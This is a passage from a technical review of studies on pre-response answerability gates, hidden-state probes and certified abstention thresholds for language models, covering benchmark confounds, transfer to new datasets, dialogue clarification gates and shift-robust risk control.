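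F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged queries that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of queries that should have been flagged that the gate caught). Averaged over four benchmarks, the gate's F1 was 88.5% with Llama-3.1-8B and 88.8% with Qwen-3-8B. The best competing probes reached 82.9% and 84.6%, and a larger model that was only prompted to judge answerability reached 83.2%. The gate adds about 2 milliseconds to the pass over the prompt, bringing the total to 54 milliseconds.

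Results varied from about 99% on a private set of business questions to about 80% on AMBROSIA, which pairs clear questions with ambiguous ones. On TriageSQL, a set of medical queries, precision was 77.2%, recall 99.8% and accuracy 85.0%. If refusals count as the positive class, as in the paper's description of the task, the gate refused almost every query it should have, but nearly a quarter of its refusals were mistakes.

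Those three figures also imply that about half of the test queries were positive, so a rule that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%. A plain linear probe reached only 70.4%, so the larger network seems necessary here. But the network did almost as well with hidden states from the first layer (85.4%) as from the middle one (87.1%). The language model has done very little processing by the first layer, so much of the gate's success may come from patterns it learned to detect in the text itself, with little help from the language model's later processing. That would not matter to an operator who keeps receiving the same kinds of queries, but Ren and colleagues note that the gate currently needs retraining for each new domain.

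### The problem with SelfAware

Wagner tested how much an answerability score depends on the wording of a benchmark. The experiment covered five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, most of them tested on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware. Logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The same kind of classifier, fitted to the model's confidence in its finished answer, reached only 0.54 to 0.67, and larger models did no better.

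The training labels put questions the model gets wrong in the same class as those it gets right, which could have created this pattern. To check, Wagner trained another direction without the wrongly answered questions. This direction still grouped them with the answerable questions, separating them from the unanswerable ones at 0.97 to 0.98.

The more serious problem is that SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions are worded differently because they come from different sources. The unanswerable ones are often philosophical. Asking the models in advance whether they could answer gave scores from 0.59 to 0.88. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.87, so most of what the probe detects on SelfAware can be detected from the vocabulary.

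For one model, Wagner also tested the SelfAware probe on questions about real and invented countries, which share no vocabulary with the philosophical questions. The probe reached 0.76, so it had learned more than the vocabulary of its training questions. A probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. Confidence in the finished answer worked very well on the country questions (0.90) because the model was less confident when it had never seen a name, but this method fails when an unanswerable question sounds ordinary.

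### False premises in real questions

CREPE, a collection of questions that people asked on a Reddit forum, avoids much of this problem. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption, and these come from the same forum and period as the rest. Wagner used 500 of each kind. The table compares the results with those on SelfAware.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
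| Word counts | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Trained classifier on answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking in advance whether the model can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking afterwards whether the answer is true | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |

The hidden states still clearly outperform the other signals, but the probe's score is no longer near perfect. Asking directly whether the premise was false scored at most 0.67, and below chance on one model. The simple difference of means scored 0.74 to 0.78, higher than logistic regression, which may have overfit.

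The probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without further training, close to the scores of probes trained on CREPE itself. Because the two datasets differ greatly in style, this is the study's best evidence that the model represents different kinds of unanswerable questions in some shared way. Researchers have also applied answerability directions found on one set of reading-comprehension questions to another, with mixed results. But the SelfAware probes still scored only about 0.7 on CREPE, while a developer who had seen only their SelfAware result would have expected 0.98.

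Wagner next set a threshold on the CREPE probe and used an exact binomial bound to certify, at 95% confidence, that the gate would admit at most 15% of questions with false premises. This worked for four of the five models, but their gates admitted only 9% to 25% of the sound test questions.

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest of these figures, admitting 25% of sound questions and 7.7% of those with false premises. Given 1,000 forum questions, a quarter of them with false premises (the usual share), it would admit about 188 sound questions and 19 with false premises. The share of false premises among admitted questions would fall from 25% to 9%, but 562 sound questions would be refused. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data for each of four models. The procedure issued a certificate about half the time, and at most 4% of the certificates proved wrong on the test data.

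### Certifying two error rates

A gate that screens for answerability still admits questions the model will get wrong. On SelfAware, Wagner therefore combined two thresholds and released an answer only if

s_A ≥ τ_A and s_C ≥ τ_C,

where s_A is the answerability score from the hidden state and s_C is the model's confidence in its answer. The first condition is a pre-response gate and the second a post-answer check.

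Wagner aimed to release as many correct answers as possible while answering at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions the model gets wrong. Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and certified the limits on another, with 90% confidence that both hold. Because the limits apply to error rates within each kind of question, they still hold if the proportion of unanswerable questions changes, unlike a limit on selective risk, provided the distribution within each kind stays the same.

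The table shows the share of correct answers each policy released on test data, where the policy obtained a certificate. The learned combination merges the two scores into one before applying a threshold.

| Model | Confidence only | Answerability only | Two thresholds | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | none | none | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | none | none | none | none |
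| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.55 | none | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 0.35 | 0.47 | none |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds released 75% of correct answers, compared with 31% for a threshold on confidence alone. Confidence hardly distinguishes unanswerable questions from wrong answers, so that threshold has to be very strict to keep out unanswerable questions. Merging the scores released slightly more correct answers, but an operator who must report the two error rates separately may prefer two thresholds.

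These percentages come from very few questions. The model answered only 16 test questions correctly, so 75% means 12 and 31% means 5. The exact 95% interval for 12 out of 16 runs from 48% to 93%. Over 100 random splits, the two-threshold policy obtained a certificate 68 times and released 59% of correct answers on average, so the headline result came from a favorable split. The learned combination leads the two-threshold policy by one question.

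The limit of 50% on wrong answers is also loose. Only 18 to 22 wrongly answered questions were available for certification, so a much tighter limit was out of reach however good the scores were. Even if the policy had withheld all 18, the bound would have been 15%. The column for answerability alone is the relevant one for a gate that must decide before the model answers. In that column, three of the five models have certificates, with 35% to 55% of correct answers getting through.

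### When the finished answer is a better guide

A model's confidence in its answer can be a better signal than its hidden states for detecting wrong answers to ordinary questions. Roy, Misra and colleagues (*Detection Without Correction*, 2026) compared the two on 500 TriviaQA questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For the five models with at least 410 million parameters, confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76, while probes read at the last prompt token had 0.60 to 0.66. Letting the probes use the first few generated tokens narrowed the gap to between 0.02 and 0.10.

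The size of the gap depends partly on how well the probe works. Roy and colleagues obtained 0.63 before generation with Qwen2.5-7B. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained 0.76 with the same model on the same benchmark, using a different probe and far more training questions. In Wagner's tests, where confidence detected unanswerable questions very poorly, hidden states predicted correct answers slightly better than confidence did in two of the three largest models and much better in the third.

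Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by adding multiples of the probe's direction to the hidden state. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers. The intervention may have been too crude, since it changed one layer at one position, or the direction may accompany errors without causing them. A gate can still use a signal that doesn't cause errors, but there is less reason to expect its connection to errors to last when the queries or the model change.

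### A signal that depends on the subject

*Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) tested a novelty-rejection gate that needs no examples of unanswerable questions. The gate averages the hidden states of answerable prompts and scores a new prompt by the angle between its hidden state and that average.

Du wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as "What is the next prime number after 29?" and the same question about the largest prime number, which does not exist. On 50 mathematical pairs, the distance had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 across three models. Sampling five answers and measuring their disagreement gave 0.30 to 0.62, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. On 30 pairs about Python expressions, the distance had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model.

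On factual pairs, such as questions about the currencies of Japan and Atlantis, the difference was not significant for any model. Du suggests that an impossible operation disrupts the structure of a mathematical question, while a question about an imaginary country has the same form as one about a real country. That is plausible, but the test used only ten factual pairs. The mathematical effect had been detectable with a sample that small, so the result rules out an equally large effect for facts but not a moderate one. The factual AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71, which is consistent with a moderate effect. These values are hard to interpret, however, because the average included the answerable prompts being tested, which makes those prompts look closer to the average than new answerable prompts would.

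Wording may also partly explain the mathematical result. The gap between answerable and unanswerable prompts was largest in layers 2 to 5, much earlier than the layers that best predict correctness on trivia. All three models had unusual hidden states for the same 19 prompts, many of which mention phrases such as "the largest prime" or "a sum to infinity". Du acknowledges that such phrases may be rare whether or not the question has an answer.

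### What a high score on one benchmark shows

A high AUROC shows that the hidden state differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. That difference could reflect answerability, vocabulary, subject matter or how well known the subject is. An operator needs to know which, because only answerability is sure to distinguish unanswerable questions in other data. Matched pairs of questions remove some of the alternatives, and a classifier trained only on the question text measures how much the rest could explain.

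Word counts are a weak baseline for that comparison because they ignore word order and nearly all meaning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of text classifier can matter, although its probe worked slightly later, 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. Hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.64 for word frequencies in the prompt and those 48 tokens. But a language model fine-tuned on the same text predicted correctness better than word frequencies did, and the hidden states did not beat every such model. Wagner's lead over word counts on CREPE therefore shows that the probe uses more than vocabulary, but it does not show that the model has private information about the premise.

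Answerability does not depend on the model, so an operator can accept a gate that relies only on the text of the question, provided its cues also work on other questions. The difference between AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.71 is larger in practice than it looks. If the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, a gate that admits 15% of unanswerable questions also admits 97% of answerable ones at an AUROC of 0.98, but only 40% at 0.71.

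## Experiments on gates moved to new kinds of question

A probe that separates SelfAware's questions almost perfectly drops to about 0.7 on forum questions with false premises. Operators seldom have labelled examples of everything users will ask, so most gates will receive questions unlike the ones used to fit them. Researchers test for this by fitting a score on one dataset, freezing it and measuring it on another. The result depends heavily on whether they also freeze the threshold, because a score can still rank new questions well when all its values shift up or down.

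### An early test on mixed questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to mark the answer to a question in a passage of text. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other collections, such as news questions or trivia. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 40% to 48% on four of the other collections and 18% on the fifth.

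By abstaining when the model gave its answer a low probability, the system could answer 48% of the mixed questions at 80% accuracy. The model was overconfident on unfamiliar material. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so no single threshold suited both halves of the mix.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a calibrator, a small classifier that uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities to predict whether an answer is right. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD raised coverage to 54%. Replacing half of its training data with questions from a collection that was new to the model and not used in the test raised coverage to 56%. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. The extra collection helped most when it resembled the test material. Training on either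 TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped with the other, but no collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

The calibrator needs the model's answer, so it is a post-answer check. All the questions in this test had answers, but Kamath and colleagues also tried to use the calibrator to detect questions in SQuAD 2.0 that the passage does not answer. It had predicted the model's errors under a shift, but it was nearly useless for this task. Even with the best threshold, the system scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a trivial baseline.

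### Directions for missing information

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a direction in the model's hidden states that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. At each layer, and at each of the last few prompt positions, they computed a candidate direction by subtracting the mean hidden state for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones. They then added each candidate to the model's hidden states and kept the one that most increased the odds of a reply beginning with "unanswerable".

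They fitted directions on four datasets that pair questions with passages: SQuAD 2.0; RepLiQA, whose documents were written for the dataset and do not appear on the web; Natural Questions; and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the hidden states. The table averages their results, with each result scored as the mean of the F1 for answerable questions and the F1 for unanswerable ones.

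| Method | Llama-3 8B, same dataset | Llama-3 8B, other datasets | Gemma-3 12B, same dataset | Gemma-3 12B, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 87 | 66 | 88 | 69 |
| Direction, original threshold | 84 | 69 | 82 | 73 |
| Direction, new threshold | 84 | 82 | 82 | 79 |

Lavi and colleagues emphasise recall, which fell on other datasets by 30.2 points for the classifier and only 7.4 for the direction. The direction's lead in F1 was much smaller, at three or four points, because some of its high recall came from refusing too often. With Llama, the direction fitted on SQuAD 2.0 caught 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but its F1 there was 49, about the same as guessing. The classifier did better than the direction on MuSiQue.

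Choosing a new threshold for each dataset helped far more than replacing the classifier with a direction. A little algebra shows why. If w is the direction, h the hidden state of a question and m the average hidden state of its dataset, the score is

w · h = w · m + w · (h − m).

The term w · m is the same for every question in a dataset. Moving to another dataset changes m, which shifts all the scores by the same amount. The order of the questions within the new dataset depends only on the second term, so it can stay intact while the old threshold becomes far too high or too low. With Llama, the direction fitted on MuSiQue detected 18.5% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions at the old threshold and 78.1% at a new one.

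The new thresholds came from labelled examples of each target dataset, which an operator facing an unfamiliar domain may not have. The main comparison also keeps the classifier's old threshold. The classifier fitted on MuSiQue caught only 11.4% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. This failure closely resembles the direction's, so a new threshold might have fixed much of it too.

The directions partly transferred to questions that were unanswerable for other reasons. With new thresholds, their F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE's false premises. Adding a large multiple of the direction made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable and 95% of answerable questions. This suggests that the direction is closely tied to the decision to decline, which is unsurprising given how Lavi and colleagues chose it. They also checked 100 misclassified questions by hand and found that 26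 had the wrong label, so some of the gate's apparent errors were faults in the data.

### The same judgment trained into a model

Luo and colleagues compared a fixed direction with two ways of training a model to judge whether a passage contains the answer. The first trains a small network that edits the model's hidden states, and the second trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Their four datasets were SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue. The table shows decision accuracy for a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over the datasets.

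| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Trained LoRA adapter | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |

The adapter was the best method on familiar data but lost about 22 points on other datasets. The editing network lost about 16, and the direction only 2.3. On the other datasets, the adapter and the editing network did slightly worse than asking the untrained model whether the passage was sufficient. For example, an adapter trained on RepLiQA judged 99.7% of RepLiQA's test questions correctly but only 69.4% of SQuAD 2.0's, compared with 85.6% for asking the untrained model. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, including one from a different family.

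The comparison gives the direction an important advantage because its threshold was the median score of each new dataset, a choice that relies on the known half-and-half balance mentioned earlier. Using the median removes the shift w · m without labels, but it requires a sample of the new questions. The trained methods got no such adjustment and chose the verdict with the higher probability.

Further experiments indicate that the adjustment accounts for much of the difference. Luo and colleagues trained another editing network to choose between two answers and an abstention. On new data, resetting its threshold from the new scores raised its accuracy by 6 to 8 points, and they attribute most of its loss to the decision rule. They also fitted a direction and a small trained classifier on three datasets and applied both to the fourth, setting both thresholds without labels. They counted a correct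 answer to an answerable question, or an abstention on an unanswerable one, as a success. The direction's success rate was only about three points higher than the classifier's on SQuAD 2.0 (82.7% against 79.7%) and RepLiQA (72.1% against 68.7%), and both scored 62.5% on the curated version of MuSiQue.

The direction's advantage over asking the model is also uneven. Directions transferred from the three other sources averaged 84.6% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, slightly below the 85.6% from asking. On RepLiQA they beat asking by about three points. Nearly all the rest of their lead came from the two versions of MuSiQue, where asking was right less than 60% of the time. A model may also decline many questions without a gate if the prompt allows it to. Adding a gate fitted on the full version of MuSiQue raised the success rate on RepLiQA from 62.2% to 74.6%, but changed it by only 0.1 points on SQuAD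 2.0 and on the curated MuSiQue.

Directions also transferred better in a larger model. Across five datasets, directions fitted on one and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.74 and a low of 0.47 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the model with 7 billion, the average was 0.88 and the low was 0.77. Two of these datasets were made by replacing text, which can be easy to detect. A direction fitted on short stories scored at least 0.98 when Luo and colleagues replaced whole documents with unrelated text, but only 0.56 to 0.68 when they deleted just the sentence that contained the answer. A transferred direction may therefore partly measure whether the passage is about the right subject, which is easier to detect than whether it contains the answer.

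### Which grounds share a signal

Most of the datasets so far contain questions that are unanswerable because a passage is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) compared three reasons a question can be unanswerable, using two datasets for each. The datasets for missing quantities were SUM and UMWP, two collections of mathematics problems. The datasets for missing passages were SQuAD 2.0 and a version of MuSiQue in which each question appears twice, once with the paragraph it needs and once with a similar paragraph in its place. The datasets for questions that nobody can answer were SelfAware and KUQ. They trained logistic regression probes on the last prompt token of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

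Each model's average AUROC within a dataset was between 0.94 and 0.98. Across all six models and both directions of transfer, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two mathematics sets and from 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage sets. Vocabulary cannot explain these results, because classifiers based on word frequencies did far worse on the mathematics and passage sets and failed completely on the closely matched pairs in SUM and MuSiQue.

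Transfer between mathematics and passage-based questions was unstable. With the layer that worked best on average across four of the datasets, AUROC between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues added the other two datasets to the average, the best layer changed in three of the models, and the range for the same pairs widened to 0.38–0.94. Between mathematics and MuSiQue, the range was 0.17–0.90. A probe with an AUROC of 0.17 is worse than chance, since it usually rates an unanswerable question as more answerable than an answerable one. Without labels for the new kind of question, an operator cannot know whether the chosen layer works well on it.

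Probes for questions that nobody can answer seemed at first to detect something different. A probe fitted on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on SelfAware but 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. But KUQ has the same vocabulary problem as SelfAware, and a classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.89 to 0.91 when transferred between the two.

To control for this, Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of each hidden state that word frequencies could predict. The remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware. Transfer from SelfAware to SUM then rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three models and stayed at 0.53 to 0.63 in the others. In those three models, vocabulary had apparently masked a signal that the two grounds share. The angles between the directions were also inconclusive, because the apparent separation disappeared when the researchers rescaled the hidden states. They conclude that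 a probe can be expected to transfer within a ground, but leave open whether different grounds have separate representations.

### From single questions to dialogue

In conversation, a question may become answerable only after several messages. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one fact at a time. The tasks were school mathematics problems, short Python functions and sentences to be written from a list of facts. Each of the 1,661 points where the model has to reply is labelled by whether the user has by then supplied everything it needs.

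Probes trained on single questions failed on multi-turn conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROC was 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models tested. They classified the information as sufficient one to two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Such a gate would let the model answer when it should ask another question. In the earliest layers, AUROC was 0.77 to 0.85, although part of that came from surface features of the text.

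Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but a score based only on how far the conversation had progressed also reached 0.93, because later turns are more likely to be answerable. Comparing conversations at the same turn removes much of this advantage. In that comparison, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a word-frequency classifier applied to the user's messages scored 0.79. The text therefore contains the information needed for the decision, but probes trained on single questions still fail to detect it.

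### What the gate added

Kamiński and colleagues also tested whole systems. For single questions, each gate used a probe trained on the other datasets. The gates raised the rate of correct behaviour, meaning a right answer or a justified refusal, by 15 to 21 percentage points over the model alone. A one-line instruction to abstain when unsure did 5 to 9 points better than the gates.

The threshold again caused the failure. In the two models examined in detail, the gate refused 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions. Its scores still ranked questions better than chance within seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but the two datasets' scores lay on opposite sides of the threshold. None of the other thresholds tried made the gate perform as well as the instruction in either model.

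The dialogue part of the trial used probes trained on other conversations from the same benchmark, so it tests whether a gate is useful, not whether it transfers. When the gate closed, the model had to ask a clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with one of the facts still hidden. In one conversation, the task was to work out how much Maria raises if she bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each. The user began by saying that there were 6 trays. The gate put the probability of missing information at 0.995, and the model asked how many muffins each tray held. After the reply, the gate's estimate was 0.79, and the model asked for the price. The estimate then fell to 0.35, below the threshold of 0.5, and the model answered $144. The user had not yet mentioned the donation, but did so in the next message, and the model corrected its answer to $108.

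The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in a correct result.

| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Gate with the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Gate that closes at random | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Recap of all user messages, no gate | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
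| Asking until no facts are left | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

Between 74% and 88% of the turns on which the gate closed lacked information, compared with 54% to 58% for a random gate that closed equally often, and asking questions at random did serious harm. But the test that the researchers had specified in advance gave a negative result. Compared with having no gate, the gate significantly improved performance in two models, reduced it in one and had no clear effect in the fourth. It never beat a simple prompting method that repeats all the user's messages before the final answer.

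Even a gate with the true labels gained at most 7.6 points more, so better detection would not have helped much. The larger problem was how the models used the clarifications. The best gate policy for every model was to ask until the user had nothing left to add, but this requires information about when the facts will run out, which a real system does not have.

The trial probably understates the value of a gate in one respect. The simulated user supplies the remaining facts even after a premature answer, so the model can correct itself. Conversations with a premature answer ended well about as often as those without one. A real user might leave with the wrong figure, and an agent might already have acted on it. Kamiński and colleagues still advise against using their gates as a safeguard, because the gates do not beat simple prompts.

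### Detectors that fail on new data

Studies of correctness have found less transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect wrong answers on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the answer, so they check answers after the model has written them. They transferred among three sets of factual questions, but performance dropped sharply for most other combinations of datasets, including those that paired biology or mathematics with another set.

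The probes' directions also differed. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. A similarity just under 0.5 means an angle of about 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" is too strong a word for some pairs. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

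Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh did not solve the problem, and neither did a mixture of 16 small networks, each able to specialise in different inputs. Azizian and colleagues also tried a threshold designed to limit the share of wrong answers accepted in a new domain. It accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the right ones. However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well on each as a probe trained for it alone, so one gate can apparently cover several domains if its training data include them all.

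*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors that judge whether a model's answer is faithful to a supplied text. On RAGTruth, a benchmark that combines three tasks, the leading detector ReDeEP had an AUROC of about 0.73 with Llama-2 7B. The paper compared it with a rule that labelled every answer in one task, writing text from structured data, as unfaithful and all other answers as faithful. This rule scored 0.71 without examining the answers, because 86% of the answers in that task were unfaithful, compared with about half in each of the other two. Within the separate tasks, ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

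On other data, performance fell to chance. Five detectors fitted on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD scored between 0.48 and 0.55, including a logistic regression probe that had reached 0.80 on RAGTruth. A new threshold could not fix rankings this poor. Dubanowska and colleagues also moved detectors between the three tasks, with similar results. That test is less informative because, at the settings they used, logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained for.

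### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure success differently. Kamiński and colleagues found that logistic regression transferred well between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, while Lavi and colleagues found that it transferred poorly between much the same datasets. The first study measured how well the scores ranked questions within each new dataset, while the second kept the old threshold. The models and the exact data also differed, but a shift in all the scores would produce both results, because it would preserve the ranking and make the old threshold wrong. The second study's less favourable result is more relevant to a gate that receives questions from several domains, because the gate must apply one threshold to all of them. A separate AUROC for each domain does not measure errors in ranking a mathematics problem against a question about a passage.

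The distance between the old and new questions also matters. Davidov and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict, while a model was still reasoning, whether its solution would be right. When they moved the network from school mathematics problems to olympiad problems, it performed about as well as one trained on the olympiad problems. Moving a network from olympiad to school problems reduced performance slightly more. This is a near shift, since both datasets require mathematical reasoning. By contrast, a direction fitted on trivia failed on the same school problems. Flexible methods, including neural networks, can evidently work across near shifts.

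Simple methods do better under far shifts, as an example with two entries of the hidden state shows. Suppose one entry reflects answerability, and its average differs by 2 between answerable and unanswerable questions, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The other reflects a quirk of wording in the training set, with a difference of only 0.4 but a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of means gives the two entries weights of 2 and 0.4. A classifier that makes the best use of the training data divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 2 and 40, so it relies mostly on the quirk. If the scores are normally distributed, this classifier's AUROC on familiar data is above 0.99, compared with 0.93 for the difference of means.

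If the wording in a new dataset is unrelated to answerability and varies with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC drops to 0.53 for the classifier but only to 0.92 for the difference of means. Real classifiers are less extreme than this because regularisation limits the size of their weights. The difference of means can also fail, since both methods would give the wording a large weight if its average differed greatly between answerable and unanswerable questions in the training data.

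The remaining contrast is that probes for missing passages transfer fairly well, while probes for correctness transfer mainly between similar tasks. One possible explanation is that checking whether a passage contains the answer is much the same task whether the passage is about history or medicine. A wrong answer can result from a forgotten date, a slip in arithmetic or a misread question, and there is no obvious reason for these to leave the same trace in the hidden state. But the answerability studies also used datasets that resemble each other more, and none of the studies moved both kinds of probe between the same datasets. The unstable results when probes were moved between mathematics and passages suggest that dataset similarity explains a good part of the contrast.

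An operator can at least tell when a query comes from an unfamiliar task. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe that identified RAGTruth's structured-data task from the hidden state with no errors, and Azizian and colleagues found that most of their datasets formed separate clusters. A gate could use this information to select a probe and threshold fitted for the task. If it has no probe and threshold for that task, refusing every unfamiliar query would be safe but would also reject many that the model could answer. Even the model in the 2020 study answered more than 40% of the questions correctly in most of the collections it had never seen.

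## Experiments on fixed thresholds, routers and updated models

A gate can fail on new questions in two ways. In a ranking failure, its score no longer separates the queries it should admit from those it should refuse, so AUROC falls and no change of threshold can fix the problem. In a threshold failure, the ranking holds but the scores rise or fall together, so the old threshold admits a different share of each kind of query. When researchers applied directions from one question set to another, much of the loss in performance was a threshold failure.

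Suppose a gate admits every query with a score of at least 8, and a shift then changes all the scores by the same amount.

| Change | Answerable queries | Unanswerable queries | AUROC | Answerable refused | Unanswerable admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 11, 10, 9, 7 | 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0.96 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| −3 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.96 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| +3 | 15, 14, 13, 12, 10 | 11, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

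In every row, the answerable query outscores the unanswerable one in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so a study that reported only AUROC would find no difference between the rows. But lowering the scores triples the number of answerable queries that the gate refuses (false alarms), and raising them triples the number of unanswerable queries that it lets through.

### A 10% risk target under nine shifts

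In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a certified threshold misses its target after a shift. They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that pick an answer from a numbered list of options. They fine-tuned each model on familiar tasks in three separate runs and tested the result of each run on nine shifted sets, for 27 tests per model. Three sets changed the subject, for example to bank customers' requests with 77 possible labels. Two changed how often each option was the right answer, and one included many requests that fitted none of the specific options. The last three reordered the options, reworded them or added a near-duplicate.

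Each threshold was meant to keep the error rate among answered queries at or below 10%, certified at 90% confidence with an exact binomial bound. The scores use the model's probabilities for the options, so these are technically post-answer checks, but a pre-response gate with a fixed threshold faces the same problem.

The simplest score was the probability of the top option. A learned score combined that probability with its lead over the second option, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. The full monitor added the total probability of the permitted options and, for the smaller model, a test of whether the answer changed when the options were reordered. It also applied a more cautious threshold to queries far from the familiar data.

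| Rule | Violations, 0.6B | Coverage, 0.6B | Violations, 4B | Coverage, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full monitor | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |
| Full monitor's score, stricter threshold for all queries | 3 of 27 | 33% | 2 of 27 | 53% |

With the smaller model, the top probability missed the target three times as often as the learned score, although the two ranked errors almost equally well. All the main scores detected errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.76 with the smaller model and 0.80 to 0.81 with the larger one. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the top probability does not suit tasks with very different numbers of options. A probability of 0.6 probably means something different with 77 options than with four.

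The full monitor did not reliably reduce violations. It had one fewer violation than the learned score with the smaller model and three more with the larger one, and five of those six violations came from a single training run. The 27 tests reuse the same questions across runs, so these small differences are weak evidence either way. Sending unfamiliar queries to a second threshold had little effect because that threshold was rarely stricter than the first. Applying the stricter of the two to every query worked best, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the results.

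At a target error rate of 5%, the full monitor had no violations, but only because it answered none of the shifted queries with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. The calibration set was too small to certify a rate that low.

Some shifts also can't be detected from individual queries. When the only change was how often each answer was the right one, detectors based on confidence or hidden states caught it in at most 1% of simulated streams. A test that compared the proportions of the model's last 50 answers with the usual proportions detected a complete change in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 queries on average. This test needs no labels, but it raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of streams without a shift.

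### Routers on familiar and unfamiliar questions

A router uses the same kind of score as a gate to choose between models. If p̂_i(x) is the predicted chance that model i answers query x correctly and c_i is its cost on a common scale, a typical router picks the model with the highest

p̂_i(x) − λ · c_i,

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money.

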